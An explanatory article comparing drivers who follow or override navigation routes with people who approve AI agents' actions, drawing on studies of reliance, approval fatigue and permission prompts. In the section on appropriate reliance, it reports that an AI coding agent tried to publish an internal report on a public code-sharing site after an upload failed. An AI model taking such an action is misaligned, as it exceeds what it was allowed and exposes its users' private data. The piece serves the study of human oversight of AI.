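# When people follow or override automated advice: drivers and route guidance compared with human approval of AI outputs

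## What is selective reliance, and why compare drivers with people who approve AI outputs?

Selective reliance means accepting some of an automated system's recommendations and overriding others. A recommendation is any option the system proposes that a person can take or refuse, such as a route, a score, a plan or a command. A person accepts a recommendation by acting on it, or letting it take effect, without changing it, and overrides it by refusing, changing or replacing it. People relied selectively on autopilots, factory controllers and navigation systems long before they did so with AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user), and much of the research comes from those older settings.

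*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) describes a trip by a 29-year-old data scientist in the Philippines. His navigation app directed him to leave the main road, wind through small residential streets and then rejoin the main road. The app showed worse traffic on the main road than he could see, where cars were moving freely, and he stayed on it.

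Now suppose a developer is working with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. (Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced these questions by default on most individual and team plans.) The agent asks for permission to run `git reset --hard`, which returns the project to its last committed version and discards any edits made since. Depending on what the developer has not yet committed, this could be harmless tidying or could erase a morning's work.

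The driver had private information, which is relevant information that a person knows or can see and the system does not. The developer may have some too, and both can reject what the system proposes. But the driver would have had to carry out the detour himself, whereas the developer is an approver, a person whose task is to allow or veto actions that an AI system proposes and would carry out itself.

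Do the same triggers lead both drivers and people who approve AI outputs to override a recommendation? A trigger is a feature of the case, the person or the recommendation that makes an override more likely. Samson and Sumi's drivers deviated, the usual term for overriding route guidance, because of unfamiliar roads, missing local context, clashes with experience and impractical detours. Each of these triggers could have a counterpart at an approval prompt, but the counterpart may have no effect there.

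The answer matters in practice because lawmakers and software companies rely on people who approve AI outputs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard that can easily fail. Driver studies can supply people's reasons for their decisions, which a log of approval clicks doesn't record. Samson and Sumi, for example, played the video of each deviation back to the driver and asked about it. No known study puts the same people in both roles, however, so applying findings about drivers to people who approve AI outputs is an inference until someone tests it.

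### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary is decades older than AI agents. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation misuse, and neglecting or underusing it disuse, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Researchers now mostly use over-reliance for accepting wrong recommendations and under-reliance for overriding correct ones. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefit of having them.

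Lee and See also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it, either because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it seems more effort than it is worth.

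In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what drivers or approvers do.

### Selective is not the same as appropriate

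A person can be very selective and still choose badly what to accept. Imagine an approver who refuses every command that contains the word "delete" and allows everything else. The rule is quick, consistent and defensible to a manager, but it would block the removal of temporary files and allow an agent to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's own agent tried to publish a report this way after an upload to an internal drive had failed.

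Selective reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct recommendations and overrides wrong ones. The "delete" rule lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. Someone may have about the right amount of trust overall and still trust the system as much in cases it handles badly as in cases it handles well.

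The definition is a little harder to apply to drivers. A driver who never takes narrow streets is also following a fixed rule, one unrelated to whether the app has found the fastest route. But if the driver has good reason to dislike narrow streets, the fastest route is the wrong one for that person, and refusing it is appropriate. An approver has less room for personal preference, since the command usually affects a project, a company or a patient as well as the approver.

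Two tendencies lead approvers to accept too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it, and it can occur from the first prompt. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention to approval requests as their number grows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat both as obstacles to overseeing agents, whose users must monitor the system while doing their own task. Approvers affected by either tendency may still refuse some requests, and it matters which ones they refuse.

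### The two measures

Two shares describe how well a person's overrides are aimed:

- the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts;
- the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides.

It is trivial to accept every correct recommendation or to catch every wrong one, but not to do both. An approver who allows everything catches no wrong recommendations, and one who refuses everything makes the system useless.

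The overall acceptance rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether an approver accepts the right recommendations and rejects the wrong ones. An approver who rejects 30 of 1,000 recommendations has an acceptance rate of 97%, the same as the approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. If the approver picks the 30 at random, each has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the approver catches 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 of the 50 on average. If all 30 are wrong, the approver catches 30 of the 50, or 60%.

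| What the approver does | Acceptance rate | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones overridden | Right outcomes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 950 |
| Rejects 30 at random (average) | 97% | 97% | 3% | 923 |
| Rejects 30, all of them wrong | 97% | 100% | 60% | 980 |

A right outcome here means a correct recommendation accepted or a wrong one rejected. Compared with accepting everything, rejecting a wrong recommendation adds one right outcome and rejecting a correct one removes one, so an approver helps only if more than half of the rejections are of wrong recommendations. The random approver does worse than no approver because, on average, 28.5 of the 30 rejections are of correct recommendations. With only 30 rejections, even a perfect approver would let through 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations.

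Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general case for decisions with two options. Write A for the acceptance rate and p for the share of recommendations that are correct. A person who cannot tell right from wrong will then end up, on average, with a share of right outcomes equal to

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

With A = 0.97 and p = 0.95, this gives 0.923, the figure in the table. As long as the system is right more than half the time, the result cannot exceed p, so indiscriminate vetoes cannot improve on the system. How much it matters which outputs the person vetoes depends on how often the system errs. In Schoeffer and colleagues' illustration, the AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and the person accepts 7 out of 10. The final accuracy can then range from 40% to 100%.

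Counting outcomes this way treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. In the example, random rejection blocks 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one it stops. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, even the random approver is worth having. This is a good reason to report the two shares separately and let people who know the harm from each error weigh them, since a hospital and a hobby programmer would weigh them differently.

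Someone who rejects recommendations blindly accepts correct and wrong ones at the same rate. The share of correct recommendations they accept and the share of wrong ones they reject therefore add up to 100%, as 97% and 3% do above. Only a sum above 100% indicates some ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

### What the measures show in experiments

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected to the simple pair of shares because a person who accepts a correct recommendation may have judged it well or may already have had the same answer in mind. They propose recording a decision before the advice arrives and another after it, and counting only the cases where the first decision differs from the advice. They then measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep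 their answer when the advice is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice, which suggests that they mostly stuck with their first answer whether or not the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. In the group that also saw which words had affected the AI's prediction, switching to correct advice rose to 38.9%, while resistance to wrong advice stayed about level at 69.5%. People in this group seem to have had some ability to tell correct advice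 from wrong advice, though the rise only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used the simpler pair of measures. In this experiment, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with explanations in words. The fuller display raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. The two shares add up to 111.6% in the first group and 112.8% in the second, so the fuller display made people more likely to follow advice of either kind and only slightly better at telling right from wrong advice.

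Final accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, which would look like a success if it were the only measure. Both figures are below the 75% that anyone could have scored by accepting every verdict. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. In job tests that permit an AI assistant, a candidate who pastes in the task and returns the reply may score as well as a skilled user, and the score then measures the AI's ability.

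*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and found the measures still fragmented. Twenty experiments had more than one step, such as deciding before the advice and again after it, and 20 tested novices. Both design choices limit how well the results apply to people who approve AI outputs. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement, and a developer facing a permission prompt has rarely worked out beforehand which command to run. A commuter's choice is closer to the experimental procedure, because the usual route serves as a first answer before the app offers another.

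Errors by the system are easier to identify when studying approvers than when studying drivers. An experimenter can plant a plainly dangerous command and see who allows it, just as Mishra and colleagues had three car experts decide in advance which prices were too high. Nobody can do quite the same for a route, because a driver who stays on the main road never learns how long the back streets would have taken that day. A researcher who wants to score that choice can compare it only with the app's own estimate.

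## Why do drivers follow or reject a recommended route?

Drivers tend to follow a recommended route when they are late, don't know the way, or would have driven roughly the same route anyway. They tend to leave it when it looks needlessly long or roundabout, when what they see on the road ahead contradicts the app, or when they dislike the street it leads to. The most detailed evidence comes from Samson and Sumi's recordings and interviews.

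### Recording the trips

Samson and Sumi recruited 17 drivers by word of mouth and through social networks. Twelve drove in the Philippines, four in Japan and one in both Canada and the United States, and 14 of the 17 were 30 or younger. All had driven for at least a year and already used a navigation app or an in-car system, and none drove for a living. They asked each driver to record a trip to work, a trip home and a trip to somewhere new or rarely visited. Many did not complete the set, which left 65 trips, of which 31 were commutes and 34 were occasional trips.

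A camera behind the mirror filmed both the road and the people in the car, while the driver's phone recorded the app's screen. A researcher rode along with three of the drivers, and the others were told to think aloud. Samson and Sumi then traced the first recommended route and the route the driver took, and marked every deviation. For each deviation, they made a clip that synchronised the camera footage with the app recording, from ten seconds before to ten seconds after. They went through these clips with the driver in interviews averaging 60 to 90 minutes.

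This procedure links a reason to a particular turn, which a general questionnaire cannot do. But the driver gives the reason afterwards, knowing how the trip went, and people can easily find a sensible explanation for something they did out of habit. Samson and Sumi analysed the interviews together with the talk in the car and do not report separately which reasons drivers gave while driving.

Seventeen people are enough to show what kinds of reasons drivers have, because after a pilot analysis of seven drivers, the other ten added only a few new themes. But the group is too small, and includes too many young Filipino drivers, to show how common each reason is among all drivers.

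### Choosing a route before setting off

Thirty-seven of the 65 trips began on the route that the app recommended and 28 on the driver's regular route. Drivers started out on the recommended route for 22 of the 34 occasional trips (65%) but for only 15 of the 31 commutes (48%), where they usually had a route of their own to compare it with. (The paper's labels for trips to work and trips home contradict each other, so only the combined figure for commutes is safe to use.)

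Before a commute, most drivers looked first at the estimated time of arrival and then at whether they knew the roads. If the recommended route was new to them, they looked for their regular route among the alternatives and compared the times. A 29-year-old entrepreneur would switch to a new route if it was at least 10 minutes faster, but not if it saved only two to five minutes. He could reject the recommendation without doubting the app's estimate, because he preferred a familiar route to saving a few minutes. Drivers cared less about familiarity when they had somewhere important to be. When running late, a software engineer and a nurse took the fastest recommended route even if they didn't know the roads.

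Many drivers followed the recommendation when it matched a route they already knew, so starting out on the recommended route did not always mean deferring to the app. Familiarity was a factor in the choice on 86.2% of trips, and a fast arrival time on only 18.4%. Even on the 37 trips (57%) that began on the recommended route, drivers chose it for the fast arrival time only eight times. That 57% is a poor guide to how often the app changed a driver's mind, because there is no earlier decision to compare it with. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by recording a decision before the advice arrived.

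Drivers who have a navigation app open may not be following it. A doctor drove her regular route to work and kept the navigation app Waze running for traffic updates. A 58-year-old self-employed man did the same because he believed the app would learn his route, but after some months it still did not list that route first. Samson and Sumi explain that such apps learn the best routes for everyone, not for one user. A 28-year-old consultant avoided following the app whenever she knew she could manage without it, because she felt "incapacitated" when it was unavailable. Others kept the guidance on from the start of a long trip but listened carefully only once they reached unfamiliar roads.

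### Leaving the route on the way

The 17 drivers deviated from the recommended route 153 times. Each deviated at least once, but 12 trips had no deviations. The drivers' explanations covered a wide range of situations.

Unfamiliar roads can lead drivers to reject a recommended route, but not always. A student in Japan, driving from his hotel to a museum, ignored the recommended route and used the road he had taken to the hotel the day before. A 50-year-old professor, however, stayed on a stretch that was new to him because it seemed reasonable and spared him a U-turn.

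Some drivers rejected a route because the traffic they saw contradicted the app. The data scientist stayed on the main road because it was flowing freely. The self-employed man skipped a turn that Waze recommended because the traffic on the new road looked as bad as the traffic he was already in.

**Closed or gated roads.** Apps sent some drivers into gated communities with restricted access or towards unexpectedly blocked roads. The drivers took another road and waited for the app to find a new route. They had little choice about deviating, because they could not get through.

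**Narrow or dark streets.** The professor refused a shortcut along a narrow lane. He thought it was a good route for local drivers who knew it, but dangerous for him in the dark if someone was walking there. Another student in Japan avoided a small back street because he was driving a rental car. All six women in the study, but only one of the 11 men, described leaving recommended roads because of poor street lighting.

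Before rush hour, Waze recommended a toll expressway to the self-employed man, but he took a smaller road parallel to it. He had not switched on the app's setting to avoid tolls because he could not tell whether the expressway was worth paying for until he was close to the turn and could see the traffic. By then he was driving and could not change the setting.

On his way to work, the software engineer refused a route that was almost twice as long as his regular one, though the app predicted it would save about two minutes. The app had marked part of his regular route in red, meaning heavy traffic, but traffic there was moving freely when he arrived. The recording suggested that the app might have mistaken the wait at a traffic light for congestion. He disliked waiting at lights, and on another trip had turned off early to avoid one he expected to be slow, but he was unwilling to drive almost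 twice as far to avoid a wait.

A driver may reject a route because of bad experience with earlier recommendations. The data scientist checks whether each recommended route includes one small road. Waze had sent him there many times and he had got stuck in traffic, so he now takes another street.

Some deviations were unrelated to the quality of the route. Most trips with a single deviation had it near the beginning or end, when drivers were leaving a parking space or looking for another car park because the first was full.

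Late drivers accepted the fastest recommendation more readily at the start of a trip, but urgency may also have led to more deviations along the way. The four urgent trips that were not for work, such as one to catch a flight, averaged eight deviations each, compared with three on trips where the driver was only going somewhere to rest. This is weak evidence, because one unusual trip out of four can raise the average a great deal.

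### How often each reason applied

Samson and Sumi sorted the reasons into four groups and reported the share of deviations each group applied to. The last column is derived from those shares.

| Group | Examples | Share of deviations | Number out of 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality and sensibility | Long, roundabout, winding or counter-intuitive routes; unnecessary tolls | 94.12% | 144 |
| Situational awareness | Traffic unlike what the app showed; blocked or gated roads; full car parks | 33.99% | 52 |
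| Perceived driving suitability | Narrow, busy or badly lit streets | 26.80% | 41 |
| Previous experiences | Unfamiliar roads; slow traffic lights; bad recommendations in the past | 1.31% | 2 |

The shares add up to 156% because drivers gave more than one reason for 78 of the 153 deviations. For example, refusing a narrow back street that was also a detour would count under both practicality and suitability.

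The paper's abstract lists unfamiliar roads first and does not mention practicality, although practicality applied to 94% of deviations. A group that broad does little to explain why a driver left the route at one junction and not at another, so the specific reasons within it are more informative. The most common reasons in Samson and Sumi's chart are that the route was "farther", "counter-intuitive" or circuitous. Counter-intuitiveness alone applied to 37.3% of deviations, but it describes a driver's judgement of the route more than the reason for that judgement. A route can seem counter-intuitive because the driver has never taken it, because it went badly last time, or because it heads away from the destination. Some of the unfamiliarity and past experience missing from the table's last row may therefore be counted in its first row.

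The figure in that last row is hard to accept anyway. Under the heading "Previous experiences (1.31%)", Samson and Sumi write that participants mostly deviated because some roads were unfamiliar. Later in the paper, they attribute 12.4% of deviations to unfamiliarity. That is 19 of the 153 deviations, whereas 1.31% is only two. Samson (2020) repeats both figures without comment in the dissertation *Motivational Techniques that Aid Drivers to Choose Unselfish Routes*. Either the 1.31% is a mistake or Samson and Sumi counted most cases of unfamiliarity under another heading. The 12.4% is the better figure to use because it explicitly refers to unfamiliarity.

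Even 12.4% is far below the 86.2% of trips on which familiarity influenced the initial choice of route. One explanation is that drivers who dislike unfamiliar roads avoid them before setting off, leaving fewer to reject on the way. Another is that drivers can easily judge familiarity from a map at home, while a detour becomes obvious only at the turn. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way a single ranking of drivers' reasons would be misleading because the order depends on when they decide.

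Heavy traffic on the recommended road explains few of the deviations. Samson and Sumi compared traffic on the road the app recommended with traffic on the road the driver chose. They report only percentages, but if these cover all 153 deviations, the recommended road must have had light traffic in 113 cases, medium traffic in 33 and heavy traffic in seven. The driver chose another road with light traffic in 110 of the 113 cases, and another road with medium traffic in 15 of the 33. Roughly eight in ten deviations were therefore between roads with similar traffic, which fits with how often drivers cited distance and directness to explain their choices.

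### What the count of 153 includes

A deviation in this study is a place where the car left the recommended route, which does not always correspond to a separate decision to reject a recommendation. When a driver left the route on purpose, the app treated this as a missed turn and kept directing the driver back, and the driver kept ignoring it. One decision could therefore be counted several times, which partly explains why two of the 65 trips had 14 or 15 deviations each, together almost a fifth of the total.

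The choice before the trip poses a similar problem. Fifty-three trips contained a deviation but only 37 began on the recommended route, so at least 16 of the trips with deviations began on the driver's regular route. On these trips, a driver who deviated at a junction may simply have been keeping to the original choice. Choosing a route at home is different from abandoning one on the road, but the totals do not fully separate the two.

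A more serious limitation is that the clips showed only the places where drivers deviated. To tell whether a feature triggers deviations, a researcher also has to know how often drivers met it and stayed on the route. Streets that seemed unsuitable were a factor in 41 deviations. Unsuitability would be a weak trigger if drivers had also accepted 400 such streets, but a strong one if they had accepted only ten. The professor who continued along an unfamiliar road shows that at least one of the reasons was sometimes present without causing a deviation. The interviews are good evidence of what drivers believe moved them and suggest triggers to test, but they cannot measure how strong those triggers are.

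### Missed turns

Some drivers left the route by accident. The entrepreneur heard an instruction to turn right in 100 metres, found four corners close together and missed the correct one. The consultant was supposed to go straight through an intersection, but concrete barriers blocked her way and she had received no instruction to leave the left lane. Trucks in the next lane made it hard to move over, so she turned left. Samson and Sumi describe most deviations as deliberate and "a number of them" as missed turns, but don't give the number.

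Missed turns aren't overrides, because the driver was trying to accept the recommendation. *The normal natural troubles of driving with GPS* (Brown and Laurier, 2012) helps to separate the two. Its participants had to follow their device as a condition of taking part, as Samson and Sumi point out, so when they left the route, trouble in following it is a more likely explanation than refusal. From video recordings of everyday driving, Brown and Laurier identified five sources of trouble:

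- the destination itself;
- complex routes;
- superfluous instructions;
- inaccurate maps or sensors;
- badly timed instructions.

They concluded that driving with GPS takes skill, because the driver has to interpret each instruction while moving. Participants had to use the device and follow its route, which makes the study useful for recognising missed turns. But it can't show how often people would have refused a route, or whether they would have used the device at all, if they had been free to choose.

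GPS tracks alone don't show why drivers leave a recommended route. Fujino and colleagues (2018) analysed four years of tracks from part of Kyoto and found that drivers often deviated at intersections with poor signs and near tourist areas. Being lost could explain both findings, but the researchers did not know which route each driver intended to take or whether the driver was following the in-car navigation system.

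Acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. One driver in Samson and Sumi's study, a 42-year-old pharmacy assistant in Japan, was surprised when her in-car system directed her away from her destination. She made the turn, but she had already asked a passenger to find the next one, and the passenger opened Waze. A record of her route would show that she followed the instruction, although by then she had stopped trusting the system and was arranging to replace it.

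### A larger survey in Atlanta

Drivers still routinely override their navigation systems, according to a survey of 1,601 UK motorists by the motoring organisation RAC, reported in TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*. The best check on the reasons given in the 17 interviews is *The Impact of Smartphone Applications on Trip Routing* by Guin, Hadi and colleagues (2021). Interviewers stopped passers-by at a street event, an arts festival and a football gathering in Atlanta in 2018, and collected 237 usable questionnaires from people who regularly drove and mainly navigated by smartphone. This convenience sample was younger and much better educated than the local population, with about 83% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 44%.

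A quarter of the Atlanta respondents said they followed the suggested route on every trip, and another 46% said they did so on 80% to 99% of trips. Only 12 of the 65 recorded trips had no deviation, but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because a driver who leaves the route at the last corner to park would probably still say they had followed it. The Atlanta respondents also used apps mostly on trips where they had little knowledge of their own for judging the advice. Among those asked about types of trip, 78% used an app for first-time trips, 74% for infrequent trips and 46% for regular commutes.

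Each respondent then gave a main reason for not following a suggested route:

| Main reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Prefer my typical route | 42% |
| Do not trust the app's route | 33% |
| Route is too complicated | 13% |
| Time saving is too small | 8% |
| Avoiding neighbourhoods | 2% |
| Other, such as an extra stop or the phone's battery | 2% |

The top answer agrees with Samson and Sumi's finding that familiarity came first in choices before the trip. Practicality is much less prominent than in their study. Complicated routes and small savings together account for 21% of the Atlanta answers, although some respondents may have distrusted the route because it looked like a detour. The difference is partly due to the questions. People who can give only one reason, and have no particular junction in mind, are likely to name a general preference, while drivers watching a clip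 of a long detour are likely to mention the detour. The survey therefore supports the importance of familiar routes, but is a poor test of why people leave a route halfway.

The survey is more useful on how large a time saving drivers want before they will change route:

| Saving required | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None (always take the recommended route) | 14% |
| 1–2 minutes | 12% |
| 3–5 minutes | 36% |
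| 6–10 minutes | 27% |
| 11 minutes or more | 11% |

The entrepreneur who wanted to save at least 10 minutes was therefore stricter than most, but not unusually so. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?*, a two-page summary of the study, gives a single threshold of three to five minutes. That was the most common answer, but more than a third of respondents wanted a larger saving. An app that reroutes everyone for the same saving will annoy some drivers and withhold changes that others would welcome. Two drivers in the recorded trips were annoyed that apps, especially Waze, rerouted them for tiny savings.

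All of these answers describe what people think they do. Guin and colleagues tried to check them against behaviour by asking respondents for four months of Google location history, and obtained 27 histories. These came only from Android phones, and only ten covered trips in the Atlanta area on at least 85% of the days. The histories also did not record which route an app had recommended, so even a complete one could not show how often a driver followed the advice. The researchers even had to infer whether a driver was using a navigation app from the density of the location points.

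Respondents may have described themselves too favourably. They thought that navigation apps made other drivers faster and less alert on neighbourhood streets, but did not report the same change in themselves. People's stated priorities can also differ from their choices. In a web survey by Pfleging and colleagues (2014), which Samson and Sumi describe, people said they considered speed more than any other factor. Yet when they had to choose a route home from work on a prototype navigation screen, only 18.4% picked the fastest one, and almost half picked the most fuel-efficient.

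In Florida, another team on the Atlanta project compared drivers' answers with data from road sensors. The sensors indicated that about 4% to 22% of traffic left the freeway when an incident blocked it, less than drivers' answers had suggested. Exaggeration explains at most part of the gap, because Guin and colleagues report that the traffic lights at the exits limited how many cars could leave. Some drivers may have wanted to take another route but been unable to reach it.

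## How does approving an AI's output differ from driving a route?

A driver has to follow a recommended route turn by turn, while a person approving an AI's output only has to let the system continue. Most of the other differences between the two roles should also make approvers accept more often than drivers, because refusing usually means extra work and the approver seldom has an alternative ready. Claude Code users do approve almost every permission prompt, but they reject many of its plans, and doctors override most drug-safety alerts they see.

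Research on approvers' decisions is recent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners respond to agents' permission requests, found no earlier work on how developers decide on individual requests as they arise. Comparing approvers with drivers therefore has to rely heavily on reasoning about how the two tasks work.

### Four forms of approval

The form of AI approval closest to accepting a recommended turn is a prompt before each action, as in Claude Code's manual mode. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates this from reviewing the code that the agent writes, because the effects of an action may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could read a private file while writing a program that looks fine, and even a careful review of the program would miss it.

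An approver may instead review the agent's plan before it starts. This is more like looking over a route before setting off. One decision covers many actions, and the approver can compare the plan with what they want done. But the agent may not keep to the plan, or the plan may leave out a harmful step. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour.

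In a third form, the system produces a score, a ranking or a draft, and a person approves or changes it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations using simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of particular races. The participants formally made every decision themselves. They showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but they followed severely biased suggestions about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington (2025).

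Finally, a person may monitor an agent that works without asking for approval, and interrupt it if something looks wrong. Each action goes ahead whether or not the person has checked it, so interruptions are the only evidence that the person was watching.

### Comparing the two roles

A permission prompt is the easiest form to compare with a recommended turn, since each calls for a choice at a particular moment.

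| Difference | Driver | Approver at a permission prompt | Likely effect on the approver | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The driver makes every turn | The system acts after one click | Accepts more | Reasoning |
| What happens by default | The car goes wherever the driver steers | The agent waits, and so does the task | Unclear | Reasoning |
| Cost of refusing | Low, because the app finds a new route | Higher, because someone must find another way to do the task | Accepts more | One experiment on a similar task |
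| Who bears the result | Mainly the people in the car | The approver, an employer or a customer | Unclear | Reasoning |
| What the person can see | The road ahead and a map | A command, often without its effects | Accepts more | Reasoning |
| Alternative at hand | Often a familiar route | Rarely another command | Accepts more | Reasoning |
| When the outcome becomes clear | By the end of the trip | Within seconds, months later or never | Accepts more over time | Reasoning |
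| Number of requests | Many instructions, but none needs an answer | Up to hundreds a day | Accepts more as requests add up | One experiment, with other possible causes |

A driver follows a route one turn at a time and can abandon it at any junction, but an AI agent's command may finish before the person who approved it has second thoughts. A driver who takes a bad detour also has to spend the extra minutes at the wheel, while a developer can do something else as the agent works. Both differences suggest that approvers will accept what they are given more often than drivers do, but no known study has tested this.

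A driver who ignores the app takes the road they would have taken anyway, which on a commute is usually the familiar one. With an AI agent, the result of doing nothing depends on the form of approval. An agent that has asked for permission stops and waits. This protects the project from an unwanted command, but it also holds up work the approver wants done, and clicking "allow" is the quickest way to restart it. If the person is only monitoring the agent, doing nothing lets every action through.

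When the AI's text is already in a draft, keeping it is a similar default. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggestions appeared automatically in the text editor, and some writers did not see keeping them as a choice. One described suggestions as "more like a default". Interviews like these show how a default can feel to the writer, but they do not measure how many more suggestions it leads people to keep.

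### The work of refusing

A driver can refuse a route with little effort, but someone who refuses an agent's command may have to explain what to do instead or do the task by hand.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people. Participants checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures, each against the company report table from which an AI had supposedly extracted it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. A randomly chosen group also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

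People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect than people who only had to click, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. Beck and colleagues emphasise the additional errors people accepted, but by the two measures of appropriate reliance, the extra work mainly made people more willing to accept both right and wrong figures.

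Four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored came with a wrong figure, and few systems in regular use are wrong so often. When errors are rare, reluctance to reject outputs would raise accuracy, though a single very harmful error could outweigh the gain.

Two other changes to the task made no meaningful difference: a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, and whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect. Attitudes mattered more. Among the about 1,200 participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall.

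### What the approver can see

Samson and Sumi's drivers often rejected a route because of something in front of them, such as a dark lane or a main road with no traffic on it. A permission prompt may give an approver much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and judged that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script it starts can contain any code.

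An approver who can't tell what a command will do seems more likely to accept it than to refuse it to be safe, because refusing has an immediate and certain downside, while the danger is only a possibility. The reports can't be used to test this, because they cover only problems, not how often people avoided one by refusing an unclear command.

People may miss an error even when all the information is on the screen. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues could see the original table every time. They caught 82% of the errors that involved a mistyped or invented number, such as one with two digits swapped, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so some of the gap may be because particular tables were hard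 to read.

Drivers are also more likely to have an alternative in mind, such as their usual route to work, whereas a developer approving a command rarely has another to use instead. A plan is easier to refuse than a command in this respect, because the developer knows the goal and may notice an unwanted step.

A driver learns during the trip how well the chosen route worked. An approver may see at once that a command has failed, but a leaked password or a corrupted file can go unnoticed for months. As long as approvals seem to go well, each one gives the approver a little more reason to allow the next. So acceptance could rise over time even among people who read every prompt, and this would look the same as fatigue in a log of clicks.

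### Who bears the result, and who is watching

A driver who follows bad directions arrives late, but when a teacher approves a wrong grade, the mistake affects the student. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, randomly labelled as coming from an AI or a person. When the score was too harsh, the unfairness that remained after the expert's review was 22% greater under the AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

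The experiment shows that an AI label can make people less inclined to correct an error that hurts someone else. It doesn't show whether they would have checked more carefully if the grade had been their own, just as a driver's route affects the driver's own trip. People may check less carefully when mistakes affect others, but a teacher or doctor who could face a complaint may check more carefully, so we can't tell by reasoning alone whether approvers would be more or less careful than drivers.

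Some drivers also answer to passengers and a company. An Uber passenger can follow the route on a phone and rates the driver afterwards. In New York, Uber considers removing drivers whose average rating falls below 4.5 out of 5. In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2018) matched Uber trips with taxi trips to form 95,357 pairs from the first half of 2016. The trips in each pair started on the same street within 15 minutes of each other and ended in the same place. Uber supplied its trip data, and Dowlatabadi worked there.

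The taxi drivers, most of whom navigated without GPS, drove about 7.4% further than Uber drivers on airport trips where a longer route raised the fare. The difference disappeared on trips between Manhattan and JFK airport, where taxis charged a flat fare. Liu and colleagues also followed 1,892 taxi drivers who later moved to Uber. In 2013, their airport trips by taxi were about 10% longer than matched Uber trips, but in 2016, as Uber drivers, they showed little sign of such detours.

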